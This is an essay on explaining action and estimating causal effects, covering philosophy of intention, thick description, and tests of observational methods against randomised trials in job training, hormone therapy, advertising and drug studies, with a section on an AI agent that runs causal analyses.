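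In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic account of what a reason explanation explains. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, while someone who answers "for no particular reason" accepts it without giving a reason.

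Reasons and causes can both be past events, so timing doesn't separate them. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay that reprints parts of the book, includes two of her examples. A man who says he knocked over a cup because he thought he saw a face at the window has given a cause, while a man who says he killed someone because "he killed my father" has given a reason. Anscombe explains the difference by saying that revenge involves ideas of good and harm. The avenger sees the killing as harm in return for harm, while the startled man didn't see anything in favour of knocking over the cup.

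One action can have many true descriptions, and it may be intentional under only some of them. In Anscombe's main example, a man pumps water into the tank of a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live. He knows someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the leaders. The pump's clicks also beat out a rhythm, but if he hasn't noticed this, he isn't tapping it out intentionally. The intentional descriptions form an order, because he moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the tank, and fills it to poison the leaders. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father.

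Anscombe denied that an intentional action has any extra feature that an unintentional one lacks. If she is right, better sensors won't detect the intention of the man pumping water in her example as an extra feature of his movements. She also denied that he can choose his intention by telling himself that he is only doing his job.

Each row in a dataset describes an event in one way, usually as it looked from outside. "Forty men crossed the river at night" may be accurate, but the men may have been deserting, and a search for the causes of river crossings could miss that.

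### Winks, twitches and stolen sheep

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz built a method on this problem of description. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy mocks the winker by copying him, and may practise in front of a mirror first. On film, all these movements look the same. A "thin description" gives only the movement, while a "thick description" includes what each boy is doing, such as signalling, mocking or rehearsing. Closing an eyelid on purpose is winking when people share a code that makes it a signal, so the winker is doing one thing rather than two.

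Geertz's own example is a story he recorded in Morocco in 1968 about events in 1912. Robbers from a Berber tribe killed two traders who were visiting a Jewish merchant called Cohen, and stole his goods. By custom Cohen could claim four or five times their value. The French, who had just arrived, had banned the trade pacts behind such claims, but a French captain unofficially told Cohen to go ahead at his own risk. With an allied sheikh and some armed men, Cohen seized the herds of the robbers' tribe. After long talks, the tribe agreed to pay 500 sheep. The French then decided Cohen must be spying for the rebels, put him in prison and took the sheep.

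A conflict database might accurately list the seizure of the herds as an armed raid, but this would put it in the same category as the robbery it was supposed to settle. The robbers' tribe recognised it as a claim for damages, which helps to explain why they rode out ready to fight and then negotiated. Geertz concluded that what anthropologists call their data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions".

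Geertz went further and said that culture is only a context in which events make sense, not a power that causes them. But his own account seems to rely on causes. He says that a confusion between Jewish, Berber and French ways of seeing the matter tripped Cohen up. This implies that Cohen might well have kept his sheep without the confusion, which is a causal claim even if no one could test it by experiment.

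### Understanding as a step towards causes

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, thought that explaining social action involved both meanings and causes. In *Definition of Sociology*, he gave the field the task of interpreting social action in order to explain its course and effects causally. For example, we can see that a man is chopping wood, but to explain why, we need to know whether he is earning a wage, stocking up for winter or working off his anger.

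Weber requires an explanation of action to fit what people actually do, because a plausible story about motives can be false. In *Methodological Foundations of Sociology* (1921), he also requires it to fit a meaning we can understand, since a real statistical regularity may explain nothing. Suppose insurgents rarely attack houses with blue doors. An army might use the pattern to forecast attacks, but Weber would want to know what a blue door means to the insurgents. If it shows that the household has paid the insurgents' tax, the pattern makes sense, and we can see that painting more doors blue won't protect anyone for long.

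In *The Methodological Foundations of Sociology*, another translation of the same work, Weber advises analysts of military campaigns to work out first what each side would rationally have done, given its aims and adequate knowledge of the circumstances. They then compare this with what happened and look for the causes of any differences. Weber's example was the 1866 war between Prussia and Austria, in which he traced such differences to causes such as false information, strategic errors and the commanders' temperaments.

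This procedure depends on getting the aims right. If the general assumes that the insurgents want territory, their habit of capturing towns and leaving the next day will look like a series of blunders, even though it would be good strategy if they wanted to bankrupt the government. There are also formal limits on how far behaviour alone can reveal aims.

### General laws or good reasons

The philosopher Carl Hempel saw no logical difference between explanations in natural sciences such as physics and cultural sciences such as history (Ringer, *Max Weber's Methodology*, 1997). In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), he considered a car radiator that cracks overnight. We explain this by citing conditions, such as that the radiator was full of water and the temperature fell below freezing, and general laws, such as that water expands when it freezes. Together, the conditions and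 laws imply that the radiator would crack. Hempel explained the migration of farmers from the American Dust Bowl to California similarly, using roughly the law that people tend to move to places with better living conditions.

On this view, any complete explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the facts in time. That would be good news for machine learning, which is very good at finding predictive regularities. But critics showed that predictive success isn't enough to make a regularity an explanation. Storms follow falling barometers, for example, so a falling barometer lets us predict a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm.

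William Dray, a Canadian philosopher of history, rejected the demand for laws in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). One of his examples is Louis XIV's decision in 1688 to relax military pressure on Holland, which let William of Orange invade England. According to the historian G. M. Trevelyan, Louis calculated that the invasion would start a long civil war in England and leave him free to conquer Europe. Dray called this a rational explanation, because it reconstructs the calculation that made the decision look like the right thing to do. We understand the decision without knowing any law about kings. Dray also argued that such a law would need so many conditions to make it true that it would apply only to Louis.

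Hempel replied that Dray had shown only why the decision was reasonable, and people often fail to do what is reasonable. To explain why Louis made it, we have to add that he was a rational agent, along with a general law that rational agents in such a situation do the reasonable thing. Hempel was surely right that Dray's account is missing something. But his law isn't much like the one about freezing water, since our evidence that Louis was rational comes largely from decisions like this one.

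### Davidson and the force of "because"

In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a different way to fill the gap. At the time, many philosophers were sure that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus and making the causal view dominant.

*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) explains that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. In its example, a man comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. He turns on the light intentionally, because he wants to, but alerts the burglar unintentionally, because he doesn't know the burglar is there. Davidson and Anscombe broadly agree up to this point.

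Davidson then points out that someone can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Suppose the insurgent commander has orders to cut a supply road that runs through a village. He also hates the village elder, who betrayed his brother. He attacks the village. Both reasons make sense of the attack, and he knows that it will serve both purposes, but he may have acted only on his orders. If he did, Davidson argues, that is true because the orders caused him to attack and the grudge did not. Davidson's case rests mainly on the lack of any other good account of "because".

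Davidson did not think this required Hempel's laws. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, he denied that any strict laws connect mental states with one another or with physical states. One event can cause another even if no law covers them under the descriptions we use. In his example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, even though there is no law about events reported on those pages.

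Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes argued that a cause must be distinct from its effect, while the desire to attack a village and the attack are connected in meaning. Davidson replied that the connection belongs to our descriptions. If we describe a patient's pain as "the pain that the dentist's drilling caused", it follows from the description that the drilling caused it, but the drilling and the pain are still two separate events.

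Another objection is that we usually know our own reasons without looking for evidence, whereas we normally discover causes by observation. Davidson answered that people can sometimes be sure of a particular cause without evidence of a general pattern. Speaks seems right to remark that this does nothing to explain how such self-knowledge works.

Davidson himself raised the hardest problem for the view that reasons cause actions. A climber is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to drop the man, but he didn't do it intentionally. So for an action to be intentional, a reason must cause it "in the right way", and nobody has given a generally accepted account of what that way is.

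Another complaint is that Davidson looks for reasons in the wrong place. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that his answer makes it hard to see where the agent's own reasons fit into the explanation. If someone asks the commander why he attacked, he will talk about the road and the supplies that travel along it, not about his own desires and beliefs.

None of these objections provides another way to tell whether the commander acted on his orders or his grudge. The general needs to know which it was, because moving the supply road might protect the village if the commander acted on his orders, but won't if he acted on his grudge.

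### Hidden causes and doubtful records

If Davidson is right, an intention is a cause missing from the records, and the methods of causal modelling apply to it. It can go into a graph, with arrows to it from the commander's orders and his past, and an arrow from it to the attack. We can ask what would have happened without the grudge, just as we can ask what would have happened without a patrol.

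That test is not always decisive. If the commander would have attacked on his orders alone or on his grudge alone, removing either one doesn't prevent the attack, so the test can't show which one he acted on. The climber's case is difficult for a different reason, because a graph that contains only his desire and his falling companion looks the same whether he let go on purpose or lost his nerve. We could tell the cases apart by adding a variable for whether he decided to let go, but nobody observed whether he did.

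On the interpretive view, the trouble starts with how people record actions, before anyone draws a graph. In the hundred districts, the data show attacks in 21 of the 50 districts with patrols and 14 of the 50 without. Suppose that in nine of the 21, soldiers heard wedding guests firing into the air and recorded it as an attack, while nobody was in the unpatrolled districts to make the same mistake. The true figures would be 12 of 50 (24%) with patrols and 14 of 50 (28%) without, so the patrolled districts would have done better even in the raw comparison. More data of the same kind would not help, because soldiers would keep recording wedding gunfire as attacks.

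A causal modeller can accept this and use separate variables in the graph for real attacks and recorded attacks, with an arrow from patrols directly to recorded attacks. But someone has to know that people in this region fire guns at weddings before anyone would think to draw that arrow. Davidson's view and the interpretive view therefore conflict less in practice than in theory. We have to know what people did before we can ask what caused them to do it, and an interpretation of what they did implies causal claims that could be wrong.

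### Theories that come before the data

The management scholars Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that AI predicts from past data, while people reason from theories about causes and can therefore believe things that the data seem to refute. Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds, so a machine heavy enough to carry a person could never fly. In 1903, after a well-known scientist's aircraft failed in public, the *New York Times* predicted that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about nine weeks after that failure.

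The Wrights studied birds too, but they looked at how birds position their wings when they turn. They had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which facts mattered. They built a wind tunnel, tested wings of different shapes, and found that earlier figures for lift were too high. Felin and Holweg quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "things are not labeled evidence in nature". LeConte and the Wrights had access to the same birds, and each had a theory about which features to record.

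Felin and Holweg go much further and conclude that language models cannot produce new knowledge except by random fluke. They imagine a model trained on everything written before 1633 and say its answers would contradict Galileo, because most of those texts put the earth at the centre of the universe. Their conclusion is out of date, since AI systems have now proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Felin and Holweg did allow in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

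A narrower version of their argument is still convincing. A proof needs no new observations, but the Wrights had to intervene because they couldn't have worked out the right wing from existing records, some of which were wrong. This limit comes from what the records contain, so it applies equally to people and machines, and a system that can design and run its own experiments overcomes it as the Wrights did.

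The example is also one-sided. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case in which the unlikely belief turned out to be true, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from delusions in advance. For example, an analyst in 2002 who was wrongly certain that Saddam Hussein had hidden his weapons could have compared himself to the Wright brothers.

### Categories that change when people use them

In *Machine Demons*, an essay in *Sociologica*, the sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra (2026) raises problems with the data themselves and argues that machine learning produces descriptions of regularities, which researchers then misread as forces that drive society.

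One difficulty is that social categories are unstable. People may change when someone classifies them, unlike an object's mass, which doesn't change when a physicist measures it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. Categories also differ between places. For example, the British and American censuses divide people by race differently. In the districts, suppose the army labels a village "hostile", sets up roadblocks and cuts off its aid. The villagers may then become hostile because of the label. A model that uses the label to predict attacks could be very accurate, and the army would take this as proof that it had classified the village correctly.

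Data also depend on the circumstances in which people produced them, a property Pardo-Guerra calls indexicality. This applies to the labels used to train a supervised learner, because someone chooses the categories, collects the cases and decides the correct answer for each. The learner can't correct those decisions, because its training treats every departure from them as an error. If the soldiers label weddings as attacks, a model must do the same to get the best possible score.

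Pardo-Guerra adds that a bigger dataset makes this worse, because a billion social media posts come from more varied and obscure circumstances than a thousand do. This is only partly true, since larger datasets can also expose a bad category. If "attacks" in patrolled districts almost never injure anyone and cluster on days when people marry, an analyst has good reason to check what the soldiers heard.

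His last argument is weaker. He claims that algorithms handle only information, in the sense of strings of signs, whereas knowledge exists only in a community that gives those signs meaning. But a scientific article is also a string of signs until someone reads it, and scientists still learn from articles. The community needs good ways to check a claim, and it can check one that came from a machine.

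### Interpretation as inference

People who work with models can fairly reply to much of this that interpreters have no direct access to meanings either. Someone who decides that a boy's closing eyelid was a wink has inferred it from evidence, such as where he was looking and whether his friend smiled, and may be wrong. If interpretation is inference from evidence, it should be possible to model it.

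Take the gunfire again, and suppose that 30% of all reports come from weddings and the rest from attacks. Soldiers hear music in 80% of the wedding cases and 4% of the attacks. When they hear music, the chance that it is a wedding is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.04) = 0.24 / 0.268, or about 90%.

An experienced interpreter may reach the same judgment without the calculation, but writing it down lets other people question each number. It also shows how the inference can fail. If the insurgents learn that soldiers ignore gunfire with music, they may play music to deceive them, like the person in Ryle's example who fakes a wink. If they do so during 40% of their attacks, the chance of a wedding falls to 46%.

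Geertz would probably have disliked the formula, but he accepted that some interpretations are better than others. He warned against judging them by their coherence, because few things are as coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. The same warning applies to detecting deception, since a good cover story is designed to be coherent. The formula has a similar weakness, because it can only divide the probability among the explanations someone has listed. The two percentages would still add up to 100 if the shots were really a signal to smugglers.

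Mökander and Schroeder (2021), in *AI and social theory*, give the boldest version of the reply. They reject the idea that society is too complex, or too affected by what people say about it, for predictive theory. In their proposed system, researchers turn existing theories into precise hypotheses, and the system ranks these by how well they fit the data. When none fits well enough, it generates a new hypothesis and repeats the process. They see no reason why the leading programme in social theory could not one day be named after a piece of software instead of a person.

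Their main example comes from the sociologist Randall Collins, who in 1980 published a prediction that the Soviet Union would collapse. In his model, a state with large resources and few neighbours to threaten it wins wars and gains territory. The larger territory is harder to supply and has more enemies along its borders, so the state eventually overreaches, loses legitimacy and breaks down. The model is a causal graph with only a few arrows, and other researchers have tested and extended it with computers.

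Collins's prediction was impressive, but it is less clear that fitting the data could establish his explanation. Mökander and Schroeder mention rival explanations of the collapse, including slow economic growth and restrictions on the flow of knowledge. Because the Soviet Union had all of these problems together and collapsed only once, telling the explanations apart requires evidence of the steps between each proposed cause and the collapse, which process tracing is meant to provide. Collins's model also doesn't explain why officers who could have stormed the Russian parliament in August 1991 held back. To explain that, we would have to know what they thought they were being asked to do.

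In 2021 Mökander and Schroeder thought that AI lacked three abilities that theorists need: expressing knowledge in meaningful concepts, transferring it from one subject to another, and creating new concepts. For instance, they complained that IBM had to train a new version of its Watson system for every task. Language models have largely solved that problem, since a single model can now answer questions about Soviet logistics and Moroccan trade pacts without retraining. The ability to create concepts matters most for the interpretive view, because a system that ranks explanations of gunfire has to include a wedding among the possible explanations before it can assign that explanation a probability.

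## Do statistical adjustments reproduce the results of experiments?

The general's decision about the patrols depends on their effect, whatever the insurgents' reasons are. The four positions first differ on how far to trust an effect estimated from records. If correlation is enough, errors should shrink as the records grow, but if causal conclusions need causal assumptions, even a huge dataset can give the wrong answer when it leaves out a confounder. Researchers can test this where an experiment has already measured the effect.

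Researchers can test statistical adjustments against a randomised trial. They replace the trial's control group, who were randomly assigned to go without the treatment, with people who went untreated for ordinary reasons, such as never having applied. They adjust for the recorded differences between the treated group and this new comparison group, then compare their estimate with the trial's result. One close match doesn't prove much, since errors can cancel, but a series of tests shows how wrong an analyst could be without knowing it.

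### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known early test in 1986. He used the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and school dropouts. The programme chose among applicants by lottery. According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), the experiment showed that training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886.

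LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The men in the programme had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 in the CPS and $19,000 in the PSID. Many of the standard regressions he tried implied that training had cut earnings by a large amount, and the estimates changed a lot with the choice of control variables. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the accurate ones.

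In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached the opposite conclusion from part of the same data. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that he was in the programme rather than the survey, given his recorded features. They compared men with similar scores, dropped survey members who resembled no trainee, and got close to the experimental result.

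Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with modern methods, several of which use machine learning. The trainees earned $8,497 less than the CPS men in 1978, yet after adjustment every method gave a positive estimate of the effect, and several came close to the experiment's $1,794. With the PSID men, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. Restricting the comparison to men who had close counterparts in the other group made the estimates agree with one another, but not always with the experiment's. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, most of the modern estimates were negative.

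Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. They used earnings from 1975, before the training. With either survey as the comparison group, every method found a large negative "effect" on those earnings. So the trainees and the survey men still differed in some way that the adjustment did not account for, even in the data where the estimate for 1978 came out right. Imbens and Xu suspect that this famous success gave researchers false confidence.

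The success was also limited to the average effect. Estimated effects for different kinds of men ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS comparison. An official who used the CPS estimates to decide whom to train would have turned away many men whom the programme helped.

### Hormone therapy and the start of the clock

By the 1990s, many observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 summary of these studies, in which women taking combined oestrogen and progestin had about a third less coronary heart disease (a relative risk of 0.66). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to hormones or a placebo, found 29% more coronary heart disease in the hormone group.

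The observational studies may have disagreed with the trials because of confounding, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes another common explanation, that the observational studies compared time on hormones with time off them, which doesn't match any trial that anyone could run. A trial follows women from the day they start treatment, whereas a study that enrols women already taking hormones misses those who had a heart attack soon after starting.

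Suppose, using invented numbers, that among 1,000 women who don't take hormones, 10 have a heart attack in each of three years. Among 1,000 who start hormones, 25 have one in the first year but only 5 in each of the next two, because the most vulnerable women have already had theirs. Hormones cause harm over the three years, with 35 heart attacks among the women who take them and 30 among those who don't. But in a study that begins in the second year, the counts are 10 and 20, so hormones appear to halve the risk. Recording more about each woman's diet or income would not correct this error.

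Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such mistakes. The analyst first writes the protocol of a trial that would answer the question, including who is eligible, which treatments are compared, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome, and then follows it as closely as the records allow. In 2008 Hernán and other epidemiologists reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the main sources of favourable findings on hormone therapy, as a series of trials of starting treatment. This removed much of the conflict with the results of the Women's Health Initiative.

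Some of the remaining difference may reflect when women started hormones rather than an error. Most women in the trial started long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that later analyses suggested a different balance of risks for women who start earlier.

The general could use the same method. For each date on which he decided where to patrol, he would compare the districts that got a patrol that day with similar ones that didn't, counting attacks from that date on. If he compared districts with long-standing patrols to the rest, he would miss any violence that the soldiers' arrival set off.

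### Five thousand facts about each user

LaLonde had only a handful of variables, and a richer dataset might have brought his estimates closer to the experimental results. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested that idea in *Close Enough?* using 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. The median experiment had 7.3 million users, and the data included more than 5,000 features, among them users' interests, past purchases and Facebook's own estimates of how likely they were to respond to an ad.

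Each experiment had a random control group that could not see the ad. The researchers excluded this group and compared users who saw the ad with users who were eligible to see it but did not. One method grouped users with similar propensity scores. The other, double machine learning, used one neural network to predict who would see the ad and another to predict who would respond, then combined the predictions so that small errors in either would have little effect on the result.

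They measured "lift", the extra responses that an ad causes as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway. The medians were:

| Response | Experiment | Propensity scores | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

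Both methods usually did better than a raw comparison of users who saw the ad and users who didn't. But going by these medians, an advertiser who trusted the better method would think its ads were almost five times as good at producing purchases as they were.

Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Whenever a user opens a page, Facebook runs an auction to choose the ad, based partly on conditions at that moment, and it doesn't normally keep those details for later analysis. The 5,000 features therefore left out much of what decided who saw the ad. Another researcher, Tunuguntla, built his own system to bid for ads, which gave him a record of every bid. His estimate closely matched an experiment. This is only one case, but he had the kind of information that the Facebook data lacked.

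### Emulating drug trials from insurance claims

The most systematic test comes from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded mainly by the US Food and Drug Administration that emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders were visible in claims, and registered each protocol before looking at how the patients on each drug had fared. It then compared people starting one drug with people starting another, matched on more than 100 characteristics.

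The results are mostly hazard ratios, meaning the rate of bad outcomes with the drug divided by the rate with the alternative. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. Four examples show how much the quality of the match varied (SOUL comes from a later stage of the project):

| Trial | Treatment | Trial result | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes drug | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
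| SOUL | Diabetes drug | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes drug | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT | Inhaler for lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the trial results and the adjusted estimates was 0.82. By a count from the published table, the unadjusted estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 13 cases and the adjusted estimate in 21. Adjustment helped, but about a third of the adjusted estimates still fell outside the interval, even though the team had picked trials that looked feasible.

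One of the misses was SAVOR-TIMI, a trial that tested a new drug against a placebo. Patients don't get placebos in ordinary care, so the team used people starting an older, much cheaper drug in place of the placebo group. Patients who get expensive new drugs are probably wealthier, and insurance claims contain little information about income, which makes that difference hard to adjust for.

The results from claims data differed from IMPACT's for another reason. Patients had to give up their existing inhalers when they entered the trial, and some lost a medicine that was working. Part of the new inhaler's advantage may therefore have come from withdrawing effective treatment from some patients in the comparison group. Doctors don't normally do this, so the claims analysis estimated a different effect, and it isn't clear that its estimate was wrong.

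Wang and Schneeweiss divided the trials into 16 that they could emulate closely and 16 that they couldn't. The correlation was 0.93 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. They made this division after the fact, which makes it weaker evidence. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (2023), Heyard, Held and colleagues found that three features accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance: treatment that started in hospital, where claims don't record drugs; a requirement to stop earlier medicines; and drugs whose effects took a long time to appear. But they chose these three after searching 1,024 combinations of features with data on only 29 trials.

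Results from other teams are less consistent. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 pairs of trials and emulations, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer emulations. In nearly all of the 106 pairs, the trial's result was public before the emulation began. An analyst who knows that result can stop adjusting once the estimate matches it, or leave a mismatch unpublished.

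Predictions made before a trial reports are a better test. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) covers seven such predictions. Six of the trials had reported by April 2026, and in four the result differed from the prediction by no more than chance could easily explain. The closest match was for SOUL, a diabetes trial, where adjustment moved the estimate from 0.54 to 0.85 and the trial found 0.86. The clearest miss was for GRADE, another diabetes trial, where the claims data suggested no difference (1.01) and the trial found a benefit (0.79). The other miss was for a comparison of two blood thinners, which the team had rated as a close emulation. The claims data gave the right direction but understated the effect, at 0.67 against 0.44 in the trial.

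A mismatch can also come from error in the trial. Two EINSTEIN trials tested the same blood thinner, one in patients with clots in the legs and the other in patients with clots in the lungs. The first gave a ratio of 0.68 and the second 1.12, both with wide margins of error. The claims data gave 0.75 and 0.67. The project counts the second comparison as a failure, but the mismatch may be due to chance in the trial.

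### An AI agent with statistical tools

Much of this work is laborious checking, which AI agents might take over. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Netflix uses for more than 100 analyses a month. A person writes a plan naming the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. The agent runs tested statistical code, checks whether the groups are comparable, and drops cases that have no counterpart in the other group. A language model then reviews the results and can decline to certify them.

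The first test used simulated datasets from a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. The organisers had generated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. On 231 datasets, the system was competitive with the 44 original entries, many of which experts had tuned by hand. The critic rated 39 of the system's estimates unsatisfactory, and these were much less accurate than the rest.

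To see what the tools added, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the datasets with varying amounts of help. With only the plan, a small sample and the location of the full data, it made up numbers unrelated to the true effects. With the full set of tools, it recovered the true effects in nine of the ten. When it could write and run its own code, its results fell in between.

The model had probably read that the answer for LaLonde's data is $1,794, so the researchers resampled the data, renamed the columns and shifted the true effect. The model's answers moved with the shift, so it wasn't reciting the published figure. Across 20 disguised versions for each survey, the full system's median error was 19% with the CPS men and 52% with the PSID men, or about $340 and $930 on an effect of $1,794. When the model wrote its own code, its errors were often larger than the effect, even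 when it was instructed to use double machine learning.

The critic did not certify the PSID estimate in 19 of the 20 versions. That may be more useful than the 19% error on the CPS. Imbens and Xu regard the CPS data with 1974 earnings as an outlier because they reproduce the experiment unusually well, and those data fail the placebo test. The simulated datasets also make adjustment easier, because the recorded variables include all the confounders. Chou and colleagues showed that good tools make a language model's analysis much more careful, though a stronger model might need less help. They leave the choice of confounders to people.

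### Method, sample size or knowledge

Better methods help. Double machine learning had smaller errors than propensity scores at Facebook, and starting follow-up on the right day changed the results for hormone therapy. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study of when to start kidney dialysis in which a trial emulation agreed with the actual trial, while traditional analyses of the same register found an association in the opposite direction. But once an analysis has a sensible design and comparable groups, the choice among modern estimators matters much less.

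Sample size matters even less. The Facebook data had 7.9 billion records, and the estimates were still badly wrong. In LaLonde's case, an analyst could discard 99% of the CPS men, keeping one for each of the 185 trainees, and raise the random error by only about 40%. (Imbens and Xu put it at 30%, but their formula gives 40%.) The small number of trainees limits the precision, so thousands of extra men improve it only slightly, and they can bias the estimate because they are so different from the trainees.

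Success most often depended on whether the records contained the factors that had decided who got the treatment, and whether the untreated people were a fair comparison. Judging both requires knowledge of the subject, such as job programmes, prescriptions or advertising auctions. This supports the view that causal conclusions need causal assumptions, but it is also fairly encouraging, because with that knowledge observational estimates were often close to the experimental results.

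Adjusting for every available variable does not replace expert knowledge of which ones to include. Hernán and colleagues point out that birthweight predicts infant death and is associated with smoking in pregnancy, so an algorithm that looks for associations would adjust for it. But among babies with low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often. Smoking can make babies small, but so can more dangerous problems such as birth defects, which are more likely among the small babies of non-smokers. An expert estimating the effect of smoking on infant death would leave birthweight out because smoking affects it.

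Testing whether an emulation finds effects that researchers already expect is a useful check, but it can mislead. RCT-DUPLICATE ran this check on 35 outcomes, such as bleeding, which should be more common with a stronger blood thinner. The results from insurance claims matched expectations for 29 of them. Five of the six emulations that failed the check still agreed well with their trials.

### Carrying results to a new setting

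All these tests treat the trial's result as correct. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that this overrates trials. A good trial gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect on the people who took part. To apply the result to anyone else, we need to know why the treatment worked and whether the same conditions hold elsewhere, and the trial alone doesn't establish either.

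In the job-training experiment, for example, the effect was $1,911 for the men whom Imbens and Xu selected for comparison with the CPS and $306 for those selected for comparison with the PSID. Both figures come from the same random assignment. Some of the gap may be chance, since the groups are small, but a city that wanted to copy the programme would need to know which of these men its own unemployed resembled, and in what respects.

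Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to apply an experiment's result to a new place. Suppose the army assigns patrols at random and finds that they cut attacks by 12 percentage points in farming districts and 2 points in towns. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is 7 points. In a province where 90% of the districts are towns, the average should be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 points. This assumes that towns in the two provinces respond alike, which the experiment can't show. If the new province is mountainous and the experiment included no mountains, there are no results from mountains to reweight. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a two-week experiment on an AI coding tool. If the tasks were mostly routine debugging, no amount of data from the experiment will show how the tool affects large code migrations.

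The RCT-DUPLICATE team proposes using observational data to extend trial findings to patient groups that no trial has covered. It first emulates a finished trial and measures how far the estimate is from the trial's result. It then uses the same data and design for the new group, and tests how the new estimate would change if it had a similar error. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy slides call the idea that the two errors are similar an "untestable assumption". The assumption seems reasonable when going from preventing blood clots after a hip replacement to preventing them after a knee replacement. It is harder to defend when the new group has already had a clot and the comparison drug is also different, because both the causes of clots and doctors' reasons for choosing a drug may have changed.

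## Can intentions be read from behaviour?

The job-training experiment could show that an estimated effect was wrong by several hundred dollars. An analyst who infers that an insurgent commander wants territory has no comparable check, because the records contain only what the fighters did. The four positions differ on whether behaviour alone is enough to establish an aim. Even if aims are hidden causes of behaviour, the analyst still has to work out which aim was present, and the same behaviour can serve quite different aims.

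### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A programmer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from observed behaviour and look for a reward function that would make it sensible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate this to revealed preferences in economics and psychology, where researchers also infer what people want from what they do. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and engineers use it to teach machines from demonstrations.

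Even a perfectly rational actor's behaviour fits many reward functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward or adding 5 to each keeps the actor's preferences in the same order, so the best choices don't change.

Suppose an armed group has not attacked a patrolled district all year. A rational group would behave this way in any of three cases. The patrols may be deterring it, because an attack would be worth 6 to the group but the soldiers would inflict losses of 10. It may be waiting, because an attack on election day would be worth far more and an attack now would reveal its hiding places. Or it may have no wish to attack, perhaps because its fighters' families live there.

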